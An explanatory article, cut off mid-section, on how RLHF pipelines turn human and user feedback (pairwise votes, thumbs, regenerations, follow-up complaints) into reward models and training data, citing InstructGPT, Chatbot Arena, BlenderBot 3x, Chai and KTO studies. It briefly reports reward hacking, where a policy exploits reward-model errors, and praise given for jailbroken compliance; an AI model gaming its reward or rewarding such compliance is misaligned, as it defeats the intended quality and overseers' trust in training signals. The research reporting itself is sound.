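# User feedback as training data for language models: how the pipelines work and how much traffic they need

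## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. A person picks the better of two responses to the same request, and the developer uses many thousands of these choices to train the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. Developers can hire people to make these judgments or collect them from users of a finished product such as a chat assistant. The training process is much the same in both cases, and its standard form was developed with hired judges.

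In pretraining, developers fit a model to an enormous body of text so that it can estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. An O'Reilly Radar article on post-training gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Someone who typed "Why do people like golden retrievers?" might get back more questions, about labradors and poodles, because web pages often list questions that way. Post-training covers everything developers do next to make the model useful. In some cases they can write down the right answer, but in many they cannot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents RLHF as a tool for those cases, where the goal is hard to specify. For example, most people can say which of two drafts of a condolence letter is better, even though few could define a good one.

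### From judgments to a reward model

In RLHF, developers collect human judgments, train a reward model on them, and optimise the language model against the reward model. Before this, they usually fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers so that it responds to requests.

First, the model generates two or more responses to one prompt, and a person picks the best one. Each comparison produces a preference pair, meaning two responses to the same prompt with a label on the preferred one.

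The second step turns the pairs into a scoring function. A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, r. To connect numbers with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

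Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

A user asks how long to boil an egg. Response A gives the time, and response B opens with a history of the egg. If a partly trained reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.73. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about 2.7 times as large. Over many similar pairs in which 73 people in 100 prefer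 the direct answer, these adjustments balance and the average loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1.

A score gap therefore predicts people's choices, and researchers can check the prediction. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a team at the AI developer Anthropic compared predicted with actual choices and found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness judgments followed the formula closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgments was slightly under-confident. Both results hold for responses like those in the training data. The team saw serious failures once optimisation pushed scores far beyond the range in that data.

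### Optimising the policy

In the third step, the language model serves as the policy, a rule that maps a conversation to a response. The policy answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step needs no human judgments beyond the limited set already used to train the reward model, so the developer can generate and score as many new responses as it wants.

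The policy does not maximise the score alone. The usual objective is

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, and the reference is the model as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. For each response the policy gives, one takes the logarithm of how much more probable that response is under the policy than under the reference, and then averages. The value is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used 0.02, at which one extra point of reward pays for a log-ratio of 50 over a whole response. That is a long leash.

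The KL penalty is there because a reward model is only reliable near the responses that people judged. Further out, its scores are extrapolations, some of them much too high, and optimisation will push the policy towards those. The policy then earns reward without delivering the intended quality, which researchers call reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that past a certain point, further optimisation against the reward model makes the true objective worse. It also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the penalty. In its experiments, which used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, the penalty raised the trained reward model's score at a given distance from the reference, without a measurable gain in the gold score. The penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a bad reward model, but it does not correct the labels.

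### Shorter routes from the same data

Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the policy stays unchanged but writes N responses to each prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the distance between the distribution of selected responses and that of the original policy as log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for 16 samples. Some researchers also call this method "rejection sampling". Here, as in Lambert's usage, that term refers to a training method in which the developer generates several responses, keeps the best-scoring ones, and fine-tunes the model on them.

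Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the exact solution to the objective above: the best policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this equation gives the reward as β · log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss on the policy's own probabilities, which ordinary supervised training can minimise. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the reference model stays in the formula, so the policy is still pulled towards it. In its basic form, DPO learns only from responses that someone has judged,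 whereas a reward model can score new ones.

Preference training of either sort is now one stage among several. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from the single pipeline of 2022 to recipes that train many specialist models and merge them. Much of the added computing power goes into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem, replaces the judge. Lambert says that preference data is now left largely with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. These are also the parts of a model's behaviour that ordinary users have opinions about.

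### InstructGPT and its annotators

InstructGPT remains the best-documented early case of the full pipeline. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, who judged responses under written guidelines. The reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts. Customers typed 26,584 of them into OpenAI's testing interface, where they were notified that the company might train on their prompts, and the annotators wrote the other 6,623.

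For each prompt, an annotator ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The set therefore held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the team dropped ties. The pairs from one prompt are far from independent, because they all come from one person's ranking. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to process each prompt's pairs as one unit.

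Annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second group, who had contributed no training data and had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and people judged independently, agreement of about 73% would mean that each annotator sided with the majority view about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. The reward models predicted annotators' choices about as often as annotators agreed with one another. In a test that split the annotators into groups, the models were 72.4% accurate for annotators whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% accurate for the others.

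Reaching this agreement took work that users of a product are never asked to do. Candidates first took a test of how closely their rankings and their flagging of sensitive content matched the researchers'. Those who were hired had detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. They had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted and skip prompts that were too unclear. They scored every response from 1 to 7, marked whether it invented facts or gave harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set. For the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed that order for the final evaluations.

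The annotators had not written most of the prompts, a weakness that instructions could not remove. Ouyang and colleagues concede that an annotator could misunderstand what a user meant, and the annotators could not see where a response would be used.

### What makes a signal clean

Whoever supplies the labels, three questions decide whether they are worth training on.

Even when annotators have clear instructions, their labels can fail to reflect the intended quality. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that its crowdworkers were told that lying is not helpful but were not expected to check facts, and that they often preferred responses with broken web links.

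In a side-by-side comparison, the label attaches to the right response because the rater chooses between the responses directly. In an ordinary conversation, a complaint in the sixth message may concern a mistake in the second response, and a developer who attributes it to the fifth response will train the model against the wrong text.

The training data needs to cover the kinds of prompts that matter, because accurate labels on other prompts don't make up for a gap. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several possible reasons instead of rejecting the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few questions with false premises for the model to handle them properly.

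Labels that pass the first two tests on average can still be wrong individually, and the kind of error matters. Label noise consists of random errors, such as a slip of the mouse or a hurried reading. Suppose 80 of 100 careful judges would prefer response A, and each label then has a one-in-five chance of being reversed. About 68 of the 100 labels would still favour A. The reward model learns a gap of 0.75 between the two responses' scores instead of 1.39, but it still ranks them correctly, and more labels make the estimate steadier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority of three annotators' labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Noise does mean that training requires more data. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that reward models improved more slowly on comparisons where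 annotators agreed least.

Systematic bias is error in a consistent direction, and more labels only reinforce it in the reward model. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and its developers thought this was probably because they had told annotators to reward expressions of uncertainty. Ten times as many annotators following the same instruction would have produced the same hedging.

An agreement rate cannot separate the two. Annotators who share a bias agree with each other, and some disagreement isn't error, because people want different things from the same request. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most of its comparisons, which hid much of this disagreement.

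### Hired annotators and product users

Annotators give developers a controlled supply of judgments, but from a narrow group of people. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. Annotators are also expensive. Lambert puts the data budgets that kept open research groups out of RLHF at around $100,000 to $1 million.

Users of a popular product already read its model's responses. They bring their own requests, so the prompts match what the model will face in use, including odd and badly phrased ones that a contractor would not think to invent. They also know what they meant. InstructGPT took four-fifths of its reward-model prompts from users but still paid for every judgment. If users provide the judgments too, the fee per label disappears, although the cost of collecting and filtering the data does not. In a product with 100 million daily users,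 one judgment a day from one user in a thousand would bring in 100,000 labels a day, about three for every prompt in InstructGPT's reward-model training set. But the developer gives up the screening test and the written instructions, and usually the second response as well, since most products show only one.

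## What users leave behind: votes, ratings, edits and silence

A user who gets a poor answer from a chat assistant can press thumbs-down, ask for another answer, edit the text, complain in the next message or close the window, and the product can log each of these actions. Explicit feedback is anything the user intends as a rating, such as a thumbs-up or a vote between two responses. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer uses to infer whether the user was satisfied.

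| Signal | Event in the log | Response it attaches to | Label | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side vote | A choice between two responses | Both responses | Preference pair, unless the user calls a tie or rejects both | Length or formatting; a wish to test the models |
| Thumbs up or down | A click under a response | Nominally that response | Single | Anger at an earlier mistake or at the whole product |
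| Star rating on request | A score, after the product asks for one | The response on screen | Single, graded | A habit of giving top marks |
| Emoji reaction | For example, a heart in one of Meta's apps | The message under the emoji | Single, usually positive | Politeness; fondness for the topic |
| Regeneration | A request for another response | The response the user replaced | Single negative; a pair only if the user preferred the replacement | Curiosity; a wish for several options |
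| Copying | A copy command | The response or the copied passage | Single positive | Pasting a doubtful answer elsewhere to check it |
| Editing | The text before and after | The edited passage | Preference pair, edited version over original | Personal taste; facts the user never gave the model |
| Accepting a code suggestion | A keystroke that inserts the code | The suggestion | Single positive, or negative if the user ignores it | Taking a rough draft in order to rewrite it |
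| Continuing | Another message | The last response, or all earlier ones | Single positive | A need to correct the model |
| Leaving | No further message | The last response or the last few | Single, of unclear sign | The user got the answer, or the phone rang |
| Returning | A new session days later | No particular response | None for a response; a measure of a whole model version | Habit; lack of an alternative |

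Preference pairs go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. For single labels, developers usually train the reward model as a classifier, which estimates the probability that a user would approve of a response:

P(approval) = sigmoid(r)

When one person chooses between two answers to the same question, that person's mood and the question's difficulty affect both answers, so their effects largely cancel out. Thumbs ratings lose this advantage. If cheerful users ask for birthday poems and worried users ask for tax advice, the classifier can predict many of the labels just by giving poems high scores, and it may learn very little about which of two poems is better.

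### Votes in a public arena

The best-known collection of side-by-side votes comes from a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and has been called Arena since early 2026. It grew out of LMSYS, a collaboration between researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and other universities. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how the site collects votes. A visitor types a prompt, and the site chooses two models to answer it, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations have little influence on it.

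The operators rank the models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula with one score per model instead of one per response. Votes that name no winner don't yield a preference pair. In the log that Chen and her co-authors studied, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. A vote after a long conversation covers the whole exchange and does not show which message decided it.

Published vote totals vary widely. The platform's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), reported over 240,000, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million. In February 2026 Arena advertised a product built on more than 5 million "real-world votes", and in June it claimed more than 82 million votes from over 700 million conversations. The last two figures probably count different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

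Outsiders can use only part of this data. The operators released a log of 1.8 million votes cast up to August 2024, with the models' names, the outcome and details such as answer length. Outsiders can use the log to rank models but not to train a reward model that reads text, because it contains no prompts or answers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced a set of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, about four times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training set.

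Conversations on the arena site differ from everyday use because many visitors come to test models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares LMSYS-chat-1M, a dataset of conversations from the site, with WildChat, a set of logs from a free chat service. The arena conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

Chiang and colleagues reported good agreement between visitors' votes and expert ratings, although they were assessing their own platform. Chen and her co-authors tested whether the same comparison gets the same verdict a year later. They used 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose within these pairs by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with enough votes in both years to compare directly, the share rose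 in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. During 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed at about two-thirds.

Harder prompts explain little of this trend, since controlling for language, content and difficulty reduced it only to 1.63 points. Individual voters, identified by network address, became harsher over time, and newcomers cast harsher first votes than earlier newcomers. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, but leaving them out hardly changed the trend. Chen and her co-authors conclude that people's standards rose as better models appeared.

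A thumbs-down is also an absolute judgment, so thumbs from different months may not mean the same thing either. A developer who pools a year of them could train the reward model to underrate newer responses. One remedy is to keep a few frozen models in service and measure how their ratings drift. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend on a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

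Comparisons resist this drift, but a vote still does not record why someone preferred an answer. A visitor may choose a response because it is correct or because it is long and neatly formatted. Since the public log includes the length of both answers, an analyst can add a term for length to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + γ · (length of A − length of B))

A positive γ means voters favour the longer answer when the two scores are equal. Ranking models by the adjusted scores removes the average effect of length. The correction is crude because it treats useful detail and padding alike.

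*The Leaderboard Illusion* raises a different objection, about how developers use the site. It reports that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there and estimates that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the arena's data. Private testing can inflate a ranking even if every vote is honest. If 27 variants were equally good and the developer published only the best score, luck alone would lift that score by about two standard errors. The operators stress openness and published their ranking code in February 2026. Anyone can now rerun the calculation, but the code does not show how many unreleased variants a developer tried.

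The votes already influence how companies build models. LMArena (2026) says that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models. It earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, so it depends commercially on some of the companies it ranks.

### How often people press the thumbs

Most products show one response at a time, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) sampled 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks in 2025. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The sample excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, so it left out people who had only briefly tried the tool. Blogs often repeat that users rate under 1% of interactions, but no original source for that figure has turned up.

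Other products get feedback more often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022. Users rated about 4% of its messages. A permanent banner said that the bot had flaws their feedback could help fix, which may explain part of the difference. Arena, a site whose purpose is voting, gets about 12 votes per 100 conversations, calculated from its totals.

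The feedback rate depends as much on whether it is measured per message, per conversation or per user as on the product. BlenderBot received feedback on 4% of messages, in 19% of conversations and from 31% of users. The Google developers rated 0.6% of turns but 2% of conversations. The share of people who have ever rated anything is higher still. In the survey behind *Constraining Participation* (2024), 400 of 526 respondents answered a follow-up question about how often they used the thumbs, which suggests that about three-quarters had used them at least once. Only 152 answered the corresponding question about written comments. A developer planning a training set needs the rate per message, which a user survey cannot provide.

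The rated messages are also not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses thumbs data from Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that people may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or notably bad.

### What the thumbs refer to

A click is useful for training only if the developer knows what the user was judging. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, found that users often disagree about this. Their study, done with the online marketplace eBay, began with 40 popular products that had generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The researchers catalogued the feedback tools in the other 32, asked 24 eBay employees to assess a selection of them, and then tested a prototype with 13 eBay users.

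Even when a feature had produced a single item, some users thought the thumbs beneath it referred to that item, and others thought they referred to the whole feature. Interpretations varied more when the screen showed several outputs, such as a generated text and a row of recommended listings. The log would show the same click in every case. Some users also didn't use the thumbs to report serious problems, because they took them for a simple vote. They looked in menus for a way to report the problem, or expected to tell the chatbot. Thumbs data may therefore miss some of the worst failures.

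Many tools also made feedback hard to give. Some hid the buttons until the user hovered over a response or pressed and held it. Others accepted praise and complaints on the website but only complaints in the mobile app. Menus of reasons often left out bias or harm. They also included labels such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", which mean little outside a product team. Several tools sent the rating before the user had seen how the company would use it, and many offered no way to take back a mistaken click.

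The prototype kept the thumbs because users mostly preferred them to stars, flags and text links. It added a short list of possible problems and a comment box, both optional, followed by a thank-you message with a link to withdraw the feedback. Most users liked the list, but most did not realise they could choose more than one item. After the tests, the researchers merged categories that users had trouble telling apart. They recommended one submission per response and a bold label above the thumbs. For complicated features, they recommended that the label name the part being reviewed.

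Thirteen people are enough to expose confusing wording, but too few to show whether the new design brings in more ratings or more accurate ones. Frik and colleagues did not measure either. eBay funded part of the work, employs two of the paper's authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, but the academic researchers ran the user tests without eBay's involvement.

### BlenderBot 3x: training on thumbs

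Meta's BlenderBot project is an early public test of whether such ratings can improve a model. Between August and November 2022, adults in the United States had about 227,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3 that they agreed to share. After a thumbs-down, the site asked whether the message was off topic, nonsensical, inappropriate or bad in some other way. The researchers roughly defined a conversation as adversarial if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations met that definition.

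To check the ratings, Meta paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the same messages. Three people judged each message, and the majority decided. The crowdworkers rated 82.5% of the unrated messages as good, compared with 89.7% of those that users had liked, so a thumbs-up added little information. A thumbs-down was more informative but far from reliable. The crowdworkers approved of 38% of the messages that users had marked off topic and 53% of those marked nonsensical. When each category is weighted by its size, they approved of roughly half of all disliked messages. Some of these disagreements may reflect differences in taste, since the crowdworkers had not taken part in the conversations.

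Xu and colleagues then trained reward models to classify messages as good or bad. A model trained on the 94,428 user ratings was 80.7% accurate, while one trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels, about a quarter as many, was 88.8% accurate. The team tried to remove careless and malicious raters by discarding the ratings of any user who disagreed too often with a model trained on the other data. This raised the accuracy of the model trained on user ratings to 82.0%, and adding the filtered ratings to the crowdworker labels raised accuracy from 88.8% to 89.2%. The test favours models trained on crowdworkers' judgments, because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages and the test included only those on which all three agreed.

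The team next chose a slightly less accurate reward model (87.5%) that had also trained on existing safety datasets. They used it to label the bot's past messages, mainly to supply ratings for the great majority that no user had rated, and trained the chatbot to make the good messages more likely and the bad ones less likely. The updated chatbot then wrote new messages, the reward model labelled them, and the team trained the chatbot again. In experiments with a smaller chatbot, training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no significant gain, but using those ratings to train a reward model that then labelled the rest of the data worked much better.

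After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new model's responses as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. In a public trial of only 957 conversations, the share of messages that users liked rose from 2.12% to 3.47%, and the share they disliked fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. The final system also used the crowdworkers' labels and the safety datasets, so its improvement cannot all be credited to the users' ratings.

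### Chai Research: training on behaviour

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company replaced most ratings with data on users' behaviour. It asked users for star ratings on 5% of responses, but 84.3% of the ratings it received were four stars, the maximum. It could get labels from conversations and regeneration requests without asking users any questions.

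The team based the continuation label on the assumption that people stop talking when they are bored. In the simplest version, the last response in a conversation counted as bad and all the earlier ones as good. A stricter version required two more messages from the user before a response counted as good. The regeneration label marked a response as bad if the user had asked for a replacement and as good otherwise. The team trained small reward models on millions of these labels, then used the models to pick the best of four candidate replies, a method called best-of-N sampling.

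The researchers then ran A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare their behaviour. In a 30-day test, they compared versions of the chatbot that each used one of three reward models with a version that used none.

| Reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
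| Not regenerate the response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users had remained active without a reward model, a gain of 30.3% would raise that to about 13%. Rewarding responses that kept users talking made conversations much longer, but avoiding responses that users would regenerate did more to bring people back. Conversation length is therefore a poor predictor of return visits, even in an entertainment app.

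Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to the content of the response. When the team delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay doubled the effect. Reward models trained on star ratings lengthened conversations much less than those trained on continuation. A model trained to predict whether a response would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but with a threshold of four the gain was only 1.2%, too small to distinguish from zero. Because so many ratings were at the maximum, the rare low scores contained most of the information.

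The paper is an unfinished preprint with some results still marked "X", but its main comparisons come from large randomised groups. They show that a reward model trained on user behaviour can change how users behave. Irvine and colleagues measured success by conversation length, regeneration and retention, which are closely related to the training labels. They did not assess whether the responses were accurate or good for users.

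In a tool for work, the continuation label can mark failed responses as successes. Nam and colleagues identified frustrated conversations among Google's developers from the wording of the developers' next messages. These conversations averaged about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for positive conversations and 4 for neutral ones. The frustrated developers kept writing because the assistant had not yet solved their problem. A reward model trained on Chai's continuation label would have counted most of the responses in those conversations as successes. Accepted code is a more direct sign of success in autocompletion, and it has served as a reward in reinforcement learning. It transfers poorly to chat, where an answer may be an explanation with nothing to accept.

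## Reading feedback in what users write next

A user asks for a bread recipe, gets one in cups and ounces, and replies, "that's wrong, use metric units". The reply contains a verdict on the recipe and an instruction for improving it, and the user gave both without pressing a feedback button. To train on the reply, a developer first has to determine that it comments on the last response and doesn't start a new request. Logs run to millions of messages, so another language model usually classifies them. The developer can then keep only the verdict and treat the recipe as a single bad example, or also use the instruction, for instance by having a model write a metric version and pairing it with the original.

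### Praise and four kinds of complaint

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such replies into five categories. One author read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-chat-1M, a set of a million conversations from the arena site, and excluded any that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations, with 101 cases in total.

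| Kind of reply | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error and how to fix it | "No. I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error only | "You're wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 |

The bread reply belongs in the second row. Requests for clarification count as negative because the response left something out, though it may have been mostly right. A second annotator relabelled part of the sample, and the two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.65 on whether a message was feedback at all. Even careful readers therefore disagree on a fair number of messages.

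The team then gave the five definitions to Mixtral, an open-weight language model, and asked it to find feedback in the same conversations. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human labels. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that were correct, was 43%, and its recall, the share of real cases it found, was about 58%. Without the definitions, when the team asked only for passages that revealed the user's satisfaction, the model returned 693, and none of them matched. Asking for a confidence score didn't help, because the model gave its top score to more than 96% of the cases.

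The method produced 173,859 examples from the whole dataset, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users complain more often because a correction may get them a better answer, while giving thanks gets them nothing.

As a first test of the data, they fine-tuned three pretrained models on 8,448 responses that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned version of the largest, Mistral-7B, to the original in 77% of comparisons. But the original had not been trained as an assistant, so almost any chat data would have helped. Most of the gain came from learning to chat, since GPT-4 as judge preferred a version fine-tuned on randomly chosen conversations to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version fine-tuned on praised responses.

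### Training on complaints without pairs

Fine-tuning only on praised responses wastes the complaints, which are most of the data. DPO cannot use them directly because it compares two responses, and a follow-up message usually judges only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns from judgments of single responses. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

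For each response, let s be the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Let z be the average of s over the policy's own responses, which is the KL divergence from the first section. KTO assigns each labelled response a value:

good response: λ_good · sigmoid(β · (s − z))

bad response: λ_bad · sigmoid(β · (z − s))

Training raises the average value, so it makes good responses more probable relative to the reference point z and bad ones less probable. The two λ weights let a developer compensate when one label is much rarer than the other. The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so a label that strongly contradicts the current policy has little effect on training. This limits the damage from some wrong labels but also slows learning from some correct ones.

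Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into two separate labels and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. KTO could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. But those labels came mainly from preference datasets rather than from a detector that is wrong about half the time. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used KTO to also train their fine-tuned Mistral model on a sample of the error reports, its win rate over the original model rose by only one to four points, depending on the judge.

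### How well a model finds the feedback

For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations, 75 from the arena site and 34 from WildChat. Complaints were common late in a conversation, and in WildChat, 85 of the 86 messages counted at the fifth turn or later contained feedback. The published results are inconsistent about how common feedback was overall. The scores for detecting any kind of feedback imply that about two-thirds of messages contained it, while the scores for separating praise, complaints and other messages imply about a quarter.

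Detecting feedback is harder when every message has to be labelled, because the detector must also avoid marking ordinary requests as feedback. Liu and colleagues wrote a longer prompt with worked examples for GPT-4o-mini. With this prompt, the model detected 69% of the feedback in short extracts that always ended in feedback. On whole conversations, its recall was 35.9% and its precision 61.1%. The earlier study's prompt, used with the same model, had lower recall (27.0%) but higher precision (76.0%).

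If the detector misses complaints at random, the developer needs more conversations, but the remaining labels are still correct. A false alarm puts a wrong label into the training set, and at 61% precision about four in ten flagged messages would be false alarms. False alarms may also be systematic, since a detector can consistently mistake certain follow-up questions for complaints.

Praise can also be a bad label even when it is detected correctly. In both datasets, the prompts that came before praise were slightly more toxic than average. The arena prompts that earned praise were also the least specific and least demanding. Liu and colleagues read them and found many attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its safety rules. These users praised the model when it complied, often to encourage it to go further, so a developer who trains on that praise teaches the model to comply.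 In WildChat, however, the praised prompts had the highest average quality, so how far praise can be trusted depends on who uses the product.

Refusals explain few of the complaints. They made up about 2.5% of arena responses and under 1% of those in WildChat, and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

### Training on responses that drew complaints

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints help a developer find and repair a model's weaknesses. They collected conversations in which the user had complained, and used GPT-4o-mini to write a new answer to each request. The prompt contained only the request in one version, and also the original response and the complaint in another. As a control, GPT-4o-mini answered requests from randomly chosen conversations. They fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per condition and repeated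 each run five times. They also trained both models with KTO on the labels alone.

GPT-4 graded the results on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions. WildBench has 1,024 longer and harder ones from real users, of which the team used 500. Higher scores are better, and WildBench scores can be negative.

| Conversations and training method | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
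|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Arena: KTO on praise and complaints | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| Arena: random requests, new answers | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| Arena: complaint cases, new answers | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| Arena: complaint cases, answers using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
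| WildChat: random requests, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat: complaint cases, new answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: complaint cases, answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from copying GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, which works even with randomly chosen requests. On MT-Bench, choosing requests that had drawn complaints raised Vicuna's score but lowered Mistral's. Answers that also took the complaint into account beat the random control in three of four comparisons.

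On WildBench, training on complaint cases gave a lower average score than training on random ones in all four comparisons, although three of the gaps were small enough to be chance. Using the complaint's content made scores clearly worse than the control every time. KTO on the labels alone lowered Vicuna's WildBench score and left Mistral scoring far below the models trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini.

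Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference between the benchmarks comes from how fully their questions are specified. WildBench questions average about 500 tokens, compared with about 90 for MT-Bench, and tend to include what the user wants. A rewrite based on a complaint often adds something the original request never mentioned. If the bread request didn't specify units, a rewrite in metric trains the model to guess them. That guess suits some users who leave the units out, but learning to guess could make the model follow explicit instructions less closely. The team did not test this explanation directly.

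They did compare the rewrites, using a reward model as judge. Given only the original request, the judge rated the answer written with the complaint above the one written without it in 19% of arena cases and 9% of WildChat cases. Giving the judge the complaint as well raised the figures to 48% and 44%. Even when judged against what the user had said they wanted, GPT-4o-mini did about as well without the complaint.

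Using the model's own next response as the better half of a preference pair would avoid the rewriting but mislabel many pairs. The judge, when shown the complaint, preferred the next response to the first in only 58% of arena cases and 74% of WildChat cases.

### WildReward: a reward model from follow-ups

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used follow-up messages to train a reward model instead. They took English and Chinese conversations from WildChat and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, classify a sample of 10,000 follow-ups. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

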